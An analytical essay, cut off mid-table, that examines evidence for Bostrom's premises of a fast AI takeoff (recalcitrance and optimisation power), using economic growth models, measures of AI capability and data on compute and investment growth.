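# Evidence for the premises of a fast AI takeoff: recalcitrance and optimisation power

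## What does the argument for a fast takeoff assume?

An AI takeoff is the transition from artificial intelligence of roughly human ability to artificial intelligence far beyond it. Writers disagree about how long it would take. Laws, institutions and safety methods could change during a takeoff that lasted decades, but if it lasted days, people would have to rely on whatever they had prepared beforehand. In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) gave the best-known argument for a fast takeoff: a machine near human level would probably be easy to improve, and a great deal of effort would go into improving it.

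In 2014 hardly anyone could check either premise, because no AI system came near general human ability or did much research. AI companies have since begun using their systems to write code and run experiments for the next ones. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, by the philosopher Toby Ord (2026), starts from this development and analyses the question mathematically.

The argument is older than Bostrom's book. Irving John Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs, made it in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better machine than people can. The better machine could do the same in turn, and an "intelligence explosion"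 would leave human intelligence far behind. In passages that the mathematician and novelist Vinge quotes in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, Good judged it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, and said it would be the last invention people need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

Good called the explosion unquestionable, but his reasoning shows only that intelligence would increase, not how fast. Suppose every machine designs a better successor, but the improvement halves each time, from 10 per cent to 5 per cent to 2.5 per cent and so on. The improvements never stop, yet no machine is ever more than about 21 per cent better than the first. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) quotes the philosopher David Chalmers on the missing step, his "proportionality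 thesis" that a given increase in a system's intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. Whether that holds is an empirical question about AI research, which Good's definitions can't settle.

### Bostrom's equation

Bostrom's fourth chapter turns the chain of machines into a rate:

Rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the quality-weighted effort that people or AI systems put into improving the system. Recalcitrance is how hard it is to make the system more capable by a given amount. Bostrom gave neither quantity a unit and called the expression relating them qualitative, but anyone who knows how much effort went into a system and how fast it improved can calculate its recalcitrance by dividing the effort by the rate of improvement.

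In this scheme, the takeoff begins when a machine matches the general ability of an ordinary adult with the information sources and tools of 2014. It ends at "strong superintelligence", a level vastly above humanity's combined ability. Somewhere between these points, the system reaches what Bostrom calls the crossover, beyond which its own work drives most of its further improvement.

Bostrom sorts takeoffs by their length. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, long enough to try different policies, train experts and negotiate treaties. A moderate one lasts months or years, which gives existing institutions time to respond but leaves no time to build new ones. A fast one lasts minutes, hours or days, and "nobody need even notice anything unusual before the game is already lost". Bostrom concedes that history offers no precedent for a fast or moderate takeoff, since the nearest parallels,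 the Agricultural and Industrial Revolutions, took decades at least. The chapter nonetheless concludes that a fast or moderate takeoff is more likely than a slow one, though a slow one "cannot be excluded". Without a precedent, the case for that conclusion has to rest on the equation's two terms, optimisation power and recalcitrance.

Bostrom considers the recalcitrance of three things that one could improve in a human-level machine. It is hardest to judge for algorithms. Their recalcitrance could be very low if everything was ready except for a single insight that had long eluded programmers. The AI might then leap from below human level to far above it. Recalcitrance could also drop suddenly in a system that combines a set of specialised tricks with a general reasoner. While the reasoner is weaker than the tricks, improving it makes no difference that an observer can see. Once it overtakes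 them, the whole system improves at the reasoner's pace.

The second is content, meaning what the system knows rather than how it thinks. Bostrom imagines a distant descendant of TextRunner, a University of Washington project that extracted facts from 500 million web pages. This system reads as fast as TextRunner and understands what it reads as well as a ten-year-old would. Its ignorance might keep its overall ability near the human level until it had mastered everything in the Library of Congress, which it would do within a few weeks.

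The remaining input is hardware. Twice the money buys roughly twice the computers, which run twice as many copies of the program. If the first human-level system ran on a personal computer, a million dollars would multiply its hardware by thousands, and custom chips might add another factor of ten or a hundred. Bostrom uses "overhang" to mean hardware or content that is available before the system can use it. He also recognised that if the first such system already needed an expensive supercomputer, nobody could scale it up cheaply.

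The second premise is that optimisation power will rise, which Bostrom expects to happen in two stages. Before the crossover, visible success attracts researchers, money and computers from outside. After it, any gain in the system's ability also adds to the effort that goes into improving it. If that effort grows fast enough, it can produce a fast takeoff even if recalcitrance stays constant or rises moderately. Bostrom predicts this growth "in the absence of" deliberate measures to prevent it, a proviso that popular retellings tend to omit. A government or a company could decide to limit the effort, and a takeoff that was slow because people had slowed it would not count against the argument.

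### What happens when recalcitrance changes

Suppose the system now does all the work of improving itself, and its effort equals its intelligence, I. Bostrom uses this simplification in a worked example. With R for recalcitrance, the equation becomes dI/dt = I/R, so how fast intelligence grows depends on how R changes as I increases. In the table, c is a constant, and the last column assumes that the first doubling of intelligence takes one year in every case.

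| Recalcitrance | Equation | Growth | Each new doubling takes | Time to grow 1,024-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant: R = c | dI/dt = I/c | Exponential | The same time | 10 years |
| Proportional to intelligence: R = cI | dI/dt = 1/c | Linear | Twice as long as the last | 1,023 years |
| Inverse to intelligence: R = c/I | dI/dt = I²/c | Infinite in finite time | Half as long as the last | Just under 2 years |

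For the bottom row, separating the variables gives dI/I² = dt/c, and integrating from a starting level I₀ gives I = I₀ / (1 − I₀t/c). The denominator reaches zero at t = c/I₀, where the formula has no finite value. If the first doubling takes a year, the second takes six months and the third takes three months, so infinitely many doublings fit into two years.

Intelligence doubles in the first year in all three cases, though by slightly different paths. Reaching a thousand times the starting level takes about two years if recalcitrance falls in inverse proportion to intelligence, ten years if it stays constant, and a thousand years if it rises in proportion to intelligence. Other cases are possible. If recalcitrance rises as the square root of intelligence, growth is quadratic, which is faster than linear growth and slower than any exponential. Growth is exponential only if recalcitrance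 neither rises nor falls as intelligence increases.

Bostrom gives a historical reason to expect recalcitrance to fall as 1/I. He supposes that a roughly constant outside effort has been doubling a system's capacity every 18 months, about the pace of Moore's law (the long-running exponential growth of computing power per dollar) combined with software advances. By the equation, constant effort produces exponential growth only if recalcitrance falls in inverse proportion to capacity. If recalcitrance keeps falling this way once the system reaches the crossover, where its own effort matches the effort from outside, the next doubling takes 7.5 months instead of 18, and the modelled capacity goes to infinity 18 months after the crossover.

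The weak point is the assumption that effort was constant. If effort had doubled each time capacity doubled, the same historical curve would imply constant recalcitrance. If effort had quadrupled each time, recalcitrance would have risen in proportion to capacity, which is the linear case. The same record of exponential progress is therefore compatible with every row of the table, and we can tell which row applies only by measuring the effort behind that progress. Moore's law does not support the assumption, since, as Ord points out, sustaining it has taken growing amounts of both labour and capital.

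This example also falls short of a fast takeoff in Bostrom's sense, since eighteen months from crossover to infinity is a moderate takeoff. To become a thousand times more capable within a day at a steady exponential rate, a system would have to double its capability about every two and a half hours. Bostrom allows for doubling times of seconds in some scenarios, but only where growth comes from algorithmic changes or an overhang and so doesn't have to wait for new hardware to be manufactured.

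Ord makes this waiting time central. In self-improvement, a system helps to build a better one, which then helps to build the next. Each round takes some time, called the "generation time", which smooth equations like those in the table leave out. If the generation time is fixed, growth can't become infinite in a finite period, however much each round adds, because only finitely many rounds fit into that period. The rule in the bottom row then produces doubly exponential growth, which is extremely fast but always finite. For growth to become infinite, the generation time must shrink towards zero quickly enough for infinitely many generations to fit into a finite period.

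Ord thinks this very unlikely. Rewriting the software around a model may take seconds, but designing a better way to train models takes months, and a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines could take decades. He doubts that anyone in the field believes in a literal infinity. He finds it plausible that progress would be exponential at a human pace, accelerate as machines take over the research, become a much steeper exponential at machine pace, and finally level off. That could still be very abrupt, since the mathematics removes the literal infinity without settling how steep the growth would get.

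### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

A year before Bostrom's book, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, framed the problem as one of "returns on cognitive reinvestment". He asked how much more ability a system would get if it gained some ability and used it to improve itself. Unlike Bostrom, he did not split the problem into effort and difficulty.

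The illustration comes from reactor physics. In a pile of uranium, the multiplication factor k is the average number of new neutrons to which one neutron gives rise. A reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1. In the first self-sustaining pile, which Enrico Fermi ran in Chicago in December 1942, k was 1.0006 and the neutron count doubled every two minutes. It was that slow only because about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons came late, from the decay of fission products. Had the prompt neutrons alone had a k of 1.0006, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second, about a thousand times as fast. The speed of growth therefore depends on both the size of the return and the delay before it arrives, which Ord calls the generation time.

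Yudkowsky sketches three outcomes. If k is below 1, the result is an "intelligence fizzle", in which most problems need exponentially more computing for each further step, so reinvested gains shrink and die out. If k is slightly above 1, machine intelligence joins the world economy and speeds it up without escaping from it. Yudkowsky attributes this view to the economist Robin Hanson, with whom he debated it at length in 2008. If the prompt k is well above 1, a system improves itself on short timescales, using computers that already exist, and takes off.

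Yudkowsky favours the last of these, and his main evidence is evolution. The human brain is about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, and the fossil record shows no sign that each step towards human intelligence took ten times as long as the one before. If blind selection could make steady progress, a process that became more capable as it went should accelerate. This is a fair reply to the claim that intelligence always demands exponentially growing resources. It is weak evidence about AI research because, as Yudkowsky allows, the difficulty of evolving a better brain and the difficulty of engineering a better program almost certainly follow different curves.

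A single k is convenient because it combines two factors, but this also makes it hard to test. A low value might mean that problems had become harder or that less effort was getting through. Economists have since framed the question in terms more closely tied to data, using the returns to research effort, r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. A few rounds of successful self-improvement would not settle the question either. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of self-improving AI, notes that gains over a limited number of generations need not imply sustained acceleration, and that a larger gain in one generation does not necessarily shorten the next.

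### Two early objections

The researcher Katja Grace, who went through Bostrom's chapter with a group of readers in 2014, found its case for a faster takeoff weak. She objected that most of the reasons for low recalcitrance describe gains that a project can make only once and has probably made already. She expected that a machine that reads quickly and well would have read most of the internet while learning to read, and that a project that could buy useful hardware cheaply would have done so before its system reached human level. She thought it conceivable that AI lacks only one key insight, but replied that progress in large fields seldom depends on a single insight and that the same argument could be made about any technology.

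Grace was also unsatisfied with the other premise. Interest in promising projects often rises without any of them coming to rival the rest of the world as a source of its own improvements. If Google makes its search engine 10 per cent faster and its staff spend 0.5 per cent of their working hours on searches, the company saves 0.05 per cent of its staff's time. This feedback is far too small to bring the company near the crossover.

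Yudkowsky had already given the best answer to the point about one-off gains when he replied to a similar argument about human evolution. Every gain is one-off in a sense, since nobody can invent the steam engine twice. The important question is whether new gains keep arriving, and anyone who expects them to stop at human level needs to explain why they would stop there.

This is correct, but limited. It supports the idea that algorithms may keep improving for a long time, but gives less support to Bostrom's claim that recalcitrance would fall around the human level. That claim requires a stock of easy gains to remain unused until AI reaches that level, and here events have favoured Grace's view. Developers train language models on a large part of the public web, using some of the largest computers in existence, long before the models reach general human ability. Little is left of the content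 overhang Bostrom imagined. A hardware overhang could still exist in another form, if the chips that train a model can afterwards run very many copies of it.

The information scientist Sebastian Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, attacked from the side of the mathematics. Let both effort and recalcitrance rise in a straight line with intelligence, so that

dI/dt = (αI + β) / (γI + δ)

with all four constants positive. As I grows, the right-hand side settles towards α/γ, a fixed rate, and growth becomes linear. Benthall adds that Bostrom never mentions the possibility of rising recalcitrance, which is a mistake. Bostrom writes that the easiest improvements often come first, and compares the process to a jigsaw puzzle, which starts easy with the corners and edges, gets harder, and becomes easy again near the end.

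Benthall's more original step is to ask why recalcitrance should rise. He takes prediction as a necessary part of intelligence and models it with Bayes's rule, which combines a prior belief with data to give an updated belief. Such a predictor might improve in four ways. It could calculate more accurately, but only until its calculations are exact, and it could calculate faster, up to the limit of its hardware. It could change its prior, but not intelligently, because the prior is by definition what it believes before seeing the evidence. Finally, it could get better data, but only by interacting with the world. A system that only rewrites its own code therefore reaches a limit, after which progress depends on chips and data whose price it does not set.

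Benthall acknowledges that his argument is not decisive. The limits he describes are real, but he does not estimate how far away they are. A limit on accuracy or speed a million times above human ability would not prevent a takeoff. Ord lists similar limits, including the best possible silicon chip, the best possible neural network and the data that anyone can collect, and notes that explosive growth could still span a very wide range of capabilities before reaching one. Benthall's model of the mind is also too simple, and a LessWrong commenter replying to *Don't Fear the Reaper* complained that it leaves out key parts of reasoning. His treatment of the prior illustrates the problem. When engineers replace a network design with one that learns more from the same data, they in effect improve the prior, and they do so by experiment.

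The claim that self-improvement depends on things outside the algorithm still holds. Bostrom would have accepted it, since two of his three routes to low recalcitrance depend on hardware and content. But he assumed that both would be readily available, while Benthall expected them to become more expensive as a system used up the cheap supply. A theory of intelligence won't settle this disagreement, because it is about prices and quantities.

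The argument for a fast takeoff therefore needs evidence for two separate claims. The first is that, at human level and for a good distance beyond, each further gain in capability takes little more effort than the last, or even less. The second is that effort stays high and grows, first through money, chips and researchers, and later through the work of the AI systems themselves. Either claim could be false while the other was true. Research could get steadily harder while spending rose fast enough to keep progress from slowing, or good ideas could remain plentiful while the money, chips or political permission to pursue them ran out.

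## How can recalcitrance and optimisation power be measured?

Intelligence, optimisation power and recalcitrance, the three quantities in Bostrom's equation, have no units. Economists have long had the same difficulty with technology, so they measure its progress by the resources it saves. If a factory makes the same goods with fewer workers and machines, its technology has improved. Researchers who study AI have adopted this method. They measure AI software by how little computing it needs to reach a given ability, and they measure research effort by the people and chips that companies devote to it.

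### Software efficiency and the uses of compute

Training compute is the amount of calculation that goes into training a model. Software efficiency, written A, is the inverse of the training compute that a developer needs to reach a fixed level of ability. If a developer can match last year's model with a third of the compute, A has tripled. Better data counts towards A, as do better algorithms. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), for example, uses the prediction error of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, as the fixed level. By 2026 developers needed only 1/700 of the 2019 training time to reach it, so on this measure A grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year.

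Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the gain in A since a base year. Suppose a company trains a model with ten times its previous compute, on software that is three times as efficient. Its effective compute has risen 30-fold, because the old software would have needed 30 times the previous compute to do as well. This measure works only if a software improvement saves the same proportion of compute on small and large training runs. Some improvements save a larger proportion on large runs, and then A has no single value.

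Anson Ho's *The Least Understood Driver of AI Progress* (2026), an essay for the research institute Epoch AI, describes another weakness in estimates of A, which concerns distillation. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 per cent of the larger model's ability with 3 per cent of its training compute. The usual method counts this as a gain of more than thirtyfold because it leaves out the compute that trained the larger model. Yet distillation only reduces the compute needed for an existing level of ability, and does not let the developer reach a higher level with the same compute. Estimates of A also cover post-training poorly. In this later stage, developers teach a model to reason or follow instructions, and companies publish little about how much compute it takes.

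Besides training models, AI companies use compute for experiments and inference. Experiment compute tests research ideas, often on small models, before anyone commits a large training run to them. Inference compute runs finished models, including any that do research. A company that uses more of its chips to run AI researchers may therefore have fewer left to test their ideas. A claim that "compute" will or won't limit AI progress is unclear unless we know which kind it refers to.

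The distinction also affects which kind of efficiency to measure. The number of AI researchers a company can run depends on how much compute inference takes, while A usually tracks training compute. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) therefore defines efficiency as useful output per unit of inference compute on tasks that AI can already do. Public data on this measure are sparse, and most estimates still rely on training efficiency.

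### The Jones model

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones published a model of how research produces technology. Applied to AI, it becomes

dA/dt = δ · R^λ · A^(1−β)

Here R stands for research effort, not recalcitrance as in the equations for Bostrom's argument. The left-hand side is the speed at which software efficiency rises, and δ is a constant that sets the units.

The exponent λ allows for duplicated work. It is an elasticity, meaning the percentage by which the speed of improvement rises when effort rises by 1 per cent and everything else stays the same. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the speed of improvement. If λ is 0.5, doubling the speed takes four times the effort, because many teams are trying the same things.

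The exponent β is the rate at which ideas get harder to find. Its effect is easier to see after dividing both sides by A, which turns the speed into a growth rate:

g_A = δ · R^λ / A^β

If β is 0, a constant research effort raises efficiency by the same percentage every year. If β is 1, the percentage gain from the same effort halves each time efficiency doubles.

This is Bostrom's equation with measurable quantities. R^λ is optimisation power, adjusted for duplicated effort, and A^β/δ is the recalcitrance of a percentage gain in efficiency. Bostrom defined recalcitrance as effort divided by the absolute speed of improvement, which here equals A^(β−1)/δ. If recalcitrance falls in inverse proportion to capacity, as he suggested, then β = 0 and a given percentage gain never gets harder to achieve. His case of constant recalcitrance corresponds to β = 1, and his case of recalcitrance that rises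 linearly with capacity corresponds to β = 2.

Measuring all research as a single number can hide differences in researchers' ability. Tadepalli gives the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. If R simply adds up effort, enough first-year computer science students, or enough copies of a mediocre AI, would do better AI research than Radford. Whether they could depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. When it is below 1, the scarcer input limits total output, and adding more of the abundant one helps less and less.

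### Why r = 1 is the threshold

Suppose research effort had been twice as large at every date. To see what that would do to efficiency, multiply both sides of the Jones equation by A^(β−1) and integrate over time:

A^β = A₀^β + βδ ∫ R^λ dt

Once efficiency has risen far above its starting level A₀, the first term on the right hardly matters. Doubling R throughout then multiplies the right-hand side by 2^λ, and so multiplies A by 2^(λ/β). That is λ/β doublings of efficiency, so the returns to research effort are

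r = λ/β

A high r can come from little duplication or from ideas that stay easy to find.

Now let AI do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can do twice as much research, so effort is proportional to A. Writing R = mA, where m is a constant, gives

g_A = δ · m^λ · A^(λ−β)

When λ is larger than β, r is above 1 and the growth rate rises as efficiency rises. Each doubling of research effort then raises efficiency enough to more than double effort again, so progress accelerates without more chips or people. When r is exactly 1, growth is exponential. When r is below 1, the growth rate falls and each doubling of efficiency takes longer than the last, although efficiency still increases without limit in the equation.

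The simple threshold assumes that a gain in training efficiency makes AI researchers cheaper to run by the same factor, and that they never have to wait for experiments. In economists' models of partly automated research, the condition for acceleration is stricter. The value of r can also change. Cunningham and colleagues consider software that already gets half the possible performance out of a chip. AI might improve it very quickly, but only by a factor of two, and after this "growth spurt" the acceleration would have to come from somewhere else.

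### Reading r off two growth rates

Nobody can observe λ or β directly, but their ratio leaves a trace in the historical record. Taking logarithms of the growth-rate equation and differentiating with respect to time gives

d(ln g_A)/dt = λ·g_R − β·g_A

where g_R is the growth rate of effort. On a steady path, efficiency grows at a constant rate, so the left-hand side is zero and

r = λ/β = g_A / g_R

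Suppose, using invented round numbers, that efficiency triples every year while research effort doubles. Then r = ln 3 / ln 2, or about 1.6, which is well above the threshold. But suppose also that half the logarithmic gain in efficiency came from larger training runs, on which some improvements help more, and would not have occurred on a fixed stock of chips. Research then accounts for only the other half, a factor of about 1.7 a year, and r falls to about 0.8.

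The difference grows quickly once AI does all the research. The table assumes that λ = 1 and that the first doubling of efficiency takes one unit of time in every case.

| r | Each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 23 per cent shorter | 4 |
| 1.0 | The same | 10 |
| 0.8 | 20 per cent longer | 26 |

These speeds depend on λ as well as r. If duplication is severe, λ and β are both small, and the pace rises or falls more slowly.

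Growth in effort is at least as hard to measure as growth in efficiency. Counting staff is easiest, and Tadepalli does this, but research also takes chips. Cunningham and colleagues propose averaging the growth rates of all inputs, weighted by what a company spends on each. They reason that a company that wants the most research for its money will shift spending between inputs until an extra dollar brings the same gain from each. At that point, an input's share of spending equals the elasticity of effort with respect to that input. Even if the company spends badly, the shares reflect which inputs its managers believe are productive.

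The choice can move r across the threshold. If the invented company, whose efficiency triples while its staff doubles, also quadruples its research chips, and spends 30 per cent of its budget on staff and 70 per cent on chips, its effort grows by a factor of about 3.2 a year. This lowers r from 1.6 to 0.93, even though the record of efficiency is unchanged.

Companies publish too little for anyone to do this calculation properly. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on what companies spend on inference for research, although OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. Total research spending, adjusted for price changes, would be an alternative, but no existing price index suits AI research, where compute gets cheaper quickly and wages don't.

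The ratio of growth rates is also exact only when efficiency grows at a constant rate. If that rate is rising, λ·g_R must be larger than β·g_A, so g_A/g_R understates r, and if it is falling, the ratio overstates r. The method therefore suits the smooth record of earlier years better than the period that matters most for a takeoff, when AI has begun to change how much research gets done.

### Two scales of ability

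Efficiency is the amount of resources needed to reach a given ability. Researchers mostly track ability itself on one of two scales, the Epoch Capabilities Index or METR's time horizon.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, combines many benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. A single benchmark is useful for only a short time, because weak models score near zero on it and strong ones soon score near 100 per cent. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, join benchmarks of different difficulty into one ruler. They give every model a capability C and every benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, and predict

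score = σ(α(C − D))

where σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent. They fitted these numbers to 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models that nobody has tested on the same benchmark can still have comparable values of C, as long as other models link their benchmarks together.

The zero point and unit size of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) are arbitrary. Epoch AI scaled the published index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Anthropic calculates its own version, AECI, which includes internal benchmarks as well as public ones, according to the web notes *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. A point on one index therefore need not equal a point on the other.

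A single index of overall capability can't describe a model fully. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on a coding benchmark than its overall capability predicted. On a benchmark that involves images, Google's Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. The benchmarks also lean towards mathematics and reasoning, developers can train for them, and the index doesn't measure a model's speed or price.

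In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, expressed AI ability in human working time. METR describes the procedure in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and for most tasks it uses the average time of the successful attempts as the task's length. It then runs an AI model several times on each task and fits a curve relating the chance of success to task length. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50 per cent chance of success.

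The hours in a horizon measure how hard a task is, and AI models usually finish much faster than people do. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on roughly a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, and always failed on another third. A two-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean an even chance on every two-hour task. The professionals also start each task without knowing the project, as a new freelancer would, so someone who knew it well might need much less time.

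Estimates of long time horizons are the least certain because METR has few long tasks. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. By May 2026 METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on its existing tasks. The trend seems more reliable than the individual estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent, although a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 either way. An error that affects all tasks in the same proportion doesn't change the growth rate, but one that grows with task length does, and ErnestScribbler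 couldn't rule out that METR's long tasks had attracted stronger professionals, which could cause such an error.

A harder limitation is that most of METR's tasks have answers that a computer can check. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) is an update that includes longer and more open-ended work, such as a task in which models had to design new evaluations for METR. The staff judged none of the designs useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). An estimate of research ability based only on the older time horizons would not have shown this weakness, which matters because choosing what is worth doing is a large part of research.

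### The problem of units

Ho and colleagues found that the best models had gained about 0.55 units of C a year. They also fitted a conversion from C to time horizon:

time horizon = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

An increase of 0.55 units corresponds to a 7.6-fold increase in horizon by this formula. The same increase corresponds to about 26 times more effective compute under their estimate of how capability responds to training compute, with a range from 16 to nearly 100 times depending on the model family used for the estimate. A year of progress therefore adds a steady amount to the index but multiplies horizon and effective compute by a large factor.

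This matters because recalcitrance is effort divided by progress. In another invented case, effort and efficiency both double every year, and progress is measured by an index that gains one point whenever efficiency doubles.

| Year | Effort | Gain in efficiency | Effort per unit of efficiency | Gain on the index | Effort per index point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
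| 3 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 4 | 8 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 8 |

Recalcitrance is constant when measured in units of efficiency, but doubles every year when measured in index points. A believer in a fast takeoff could cite the fourth column and a sceptic could cite the last, and both would be accurate. With either measure, r is 1, which is exactly the threshold.

The ratio r avoids part of the problem by comparing doublings with doublings, but its numerator must still be the right quantity. The threshold of 1 is meaningful because doubling efficiency lets the same chips do twice the research. Replacing efficiency with time horizon would give a different r, and 1 would no longer be a meaningful threshold, because a model with twice the horizon doesn't do twice the research.

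Equal multiples on a time-horizon scale may not represent equal gains in capability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-examined 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of between two and 30 minutes differed little in how hard they were for AI. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Horizons could double at regular intervals even if the real pace of improvement were changing.

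Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, doubts that any scale of AI ability has equal steps. Benchmarks may show that one model is better than another without showing how much better, and a small rise in score could reflect a large gain in ability or almost none. If so, such scores can't show whether ability is accelerating. Ho and colleagues get evenly spaced units, but only by assuming the S-shaped curve.

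This objection applies less to software efficiency, which can be measured by comparing the compute used to train an old model and a new one that are equally good. Compute has a true zero and equal units, so it is meaningful to say that a given ability now takes a third of the compute. The comparison doesn't establish whether two models with equal scores are equally good, or how much harder it is to reach an ability that no model yet has than to reach an existing one with less compute.

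## How fast have money, chips and people flowed into AI, and can that continue?

Bostrom predicted that visible success would draw money, computers and researchers into AI even before the systems could do much to improve themselves. In the year after OpenAI launched ChatGPT in late 2022, the AI-related sales of Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, more than quadrupled, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). This inflow is the part of optimisation power that comes from people rather than from AI systems, and much of it can now be measured from company accounts and chip sales.

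### Growth in each input

Most figures in the table come from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November 2026, and the datasets behind it. Data on the growth of training datasets come from Our World in Data. The ranges in parentheses are 90 per cent intervals.

| Input | Growth per year | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Compute in the largest language-model training runs | 5-fold (4 to 6) | Since 2020 |
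| Cost of the largest training runs | 3.5-fold | Current trend |
| AI computing power sold per quarter | 2.5-fold | Since 2024 |
| Capital spending by five large technology companies | 1.7-fold | Mid-2023 to early 2026 |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49-fold (1.36 to 1.66) | 2023 to 2025 |
| Size of language-model training datasets | 3-fold | Since 2010 |

Training compute has grown fastest, but its recent growth is uncertain because data on closed models have been sparse since early 2025. The largest run that Epoch AI lists, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Counting from 2016, the cost of such runs grew about 2.4-fold a year (2.0 to 2.9), and it now seems to be rising faster. Even at the 2.4-fold rate, the largest runs would cost more than a billion dollars by 2027.

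According to Epoch AI, chipmakers had sold computing capacity equivalent to about 20 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, by the end of 2025, and the world's stock had tripled within the year. Sales of new computing power grew about sixfold in 2023 and have grown more slowly since. Epoch AI sees hints of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect the wait for Nvidia's next generation of chips. Capacity to run AI agents has grown faster than raw computing power, rising 4.6-fold over one year compared with 2.6-fold. The measure of agent capacity, from Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, accounts for memory and communication between chips.

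Most of the money goes through a few companies. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the combined capital spending of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta at more than $210 billion for the third quarter of 2026, up 84 per cent in a year. The four expect to spend between $720 billion and $740 billion in all of 2026. The Next Web (2026), citing figures compiled by Reuters, reported that Wall Street's forecast of AI capital spending for the year rose from about $485 billion in January to about $730 billion in July. Some of the four companies' spending has little to do with AI. Of the $78.7 billion that Amazon spent in the third quarter, $51.1 billion went to its cloud division.

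Staff numbers have grown more slowly than compute. According to Epoch AI's data, OpenAI's workforce grows about 1.7-fold a year and Anthropic's about threefold, counting salespeople and lawyers as well as researchers. OpenAI's computing power has grown about fourfold a year. Under the spending-weighted average that Cunningham and colleagues propose, OpenAI's research effort must have grown between 1.7-fold and fourfold a year, provided that research kept the same share of the company's staff and chips. Equal weights would give 2.6-fold. The true weight on compute may be higher or lower than that on staff, but it is large, since close to half of OpenAI's costs in 2025 went to Microsoft, its biggest supplier of compute, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.

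Spending overstates effort when it bids up the price of something scarce. Paying the same researcher ten times as much does not increase a company's optimisation power. In 2025 Mark Zuckerberg offered top researchers enormous pay packages to join Meta's new AI laboratory. Hiring researchers from other companies adds to the world's research effort only if they get more done at Meta or if high pay brings new people into the field.

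Records are poorest for training data. Companies seldom disclose what they pay for it, so researchers track its size instead. GPT-2 was trained on about 4 billion tokens, the word fragments that a language model processes. GPT-4, four years later, was trained on almost 13 trillion. This increase of more than 3,000-fold doesn't show how much spending grew, because much of the text came free from the public web, while a small set of problems commissioned from experts can be expensive and barely add to the token count.

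### How much was bought, and how much became cheaper

A company can get more compute by spending more or by getting more for each dollar. If training compute grows fivefold a year and its cost grows 3.5-fold, the remaining factor is

5 / 3.5 ≈ 1.43

which is close to the 1.49-fold yearly gain in chip performance per dollar that Epoch AI calculated from sales of 24 kinds of chip. Since the factors multiply, their logarithms show how much each contributes. The logarithm of 3.5 is 78 per cent of the logarithm of 5, so developers bought nearly four-fifths of the growth, and cheaper computing supplied the rest. Over five years, compute at these rates rises about 3,100-fold, from 525 times the money and six times the compute per dollar.

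A training run's compute is the number of chips multiplied by the speed of each chip and the length of the run. Epoch AI fitted a trend to each of these three factors for leading models since 2018.

| Source of growth | Factor per year (10th to 90th percentile) | Logarithm | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| More chips | 1.69 (1.50 to 1.91) | 0.52 | Two-fifths |
| Longer runs | 1.53 (1.37 to 1.71) | 0.43 | One-third |
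| Faster chips | 1.41 (1.36 to 1.48) | 0.34 | Just over a quarter |

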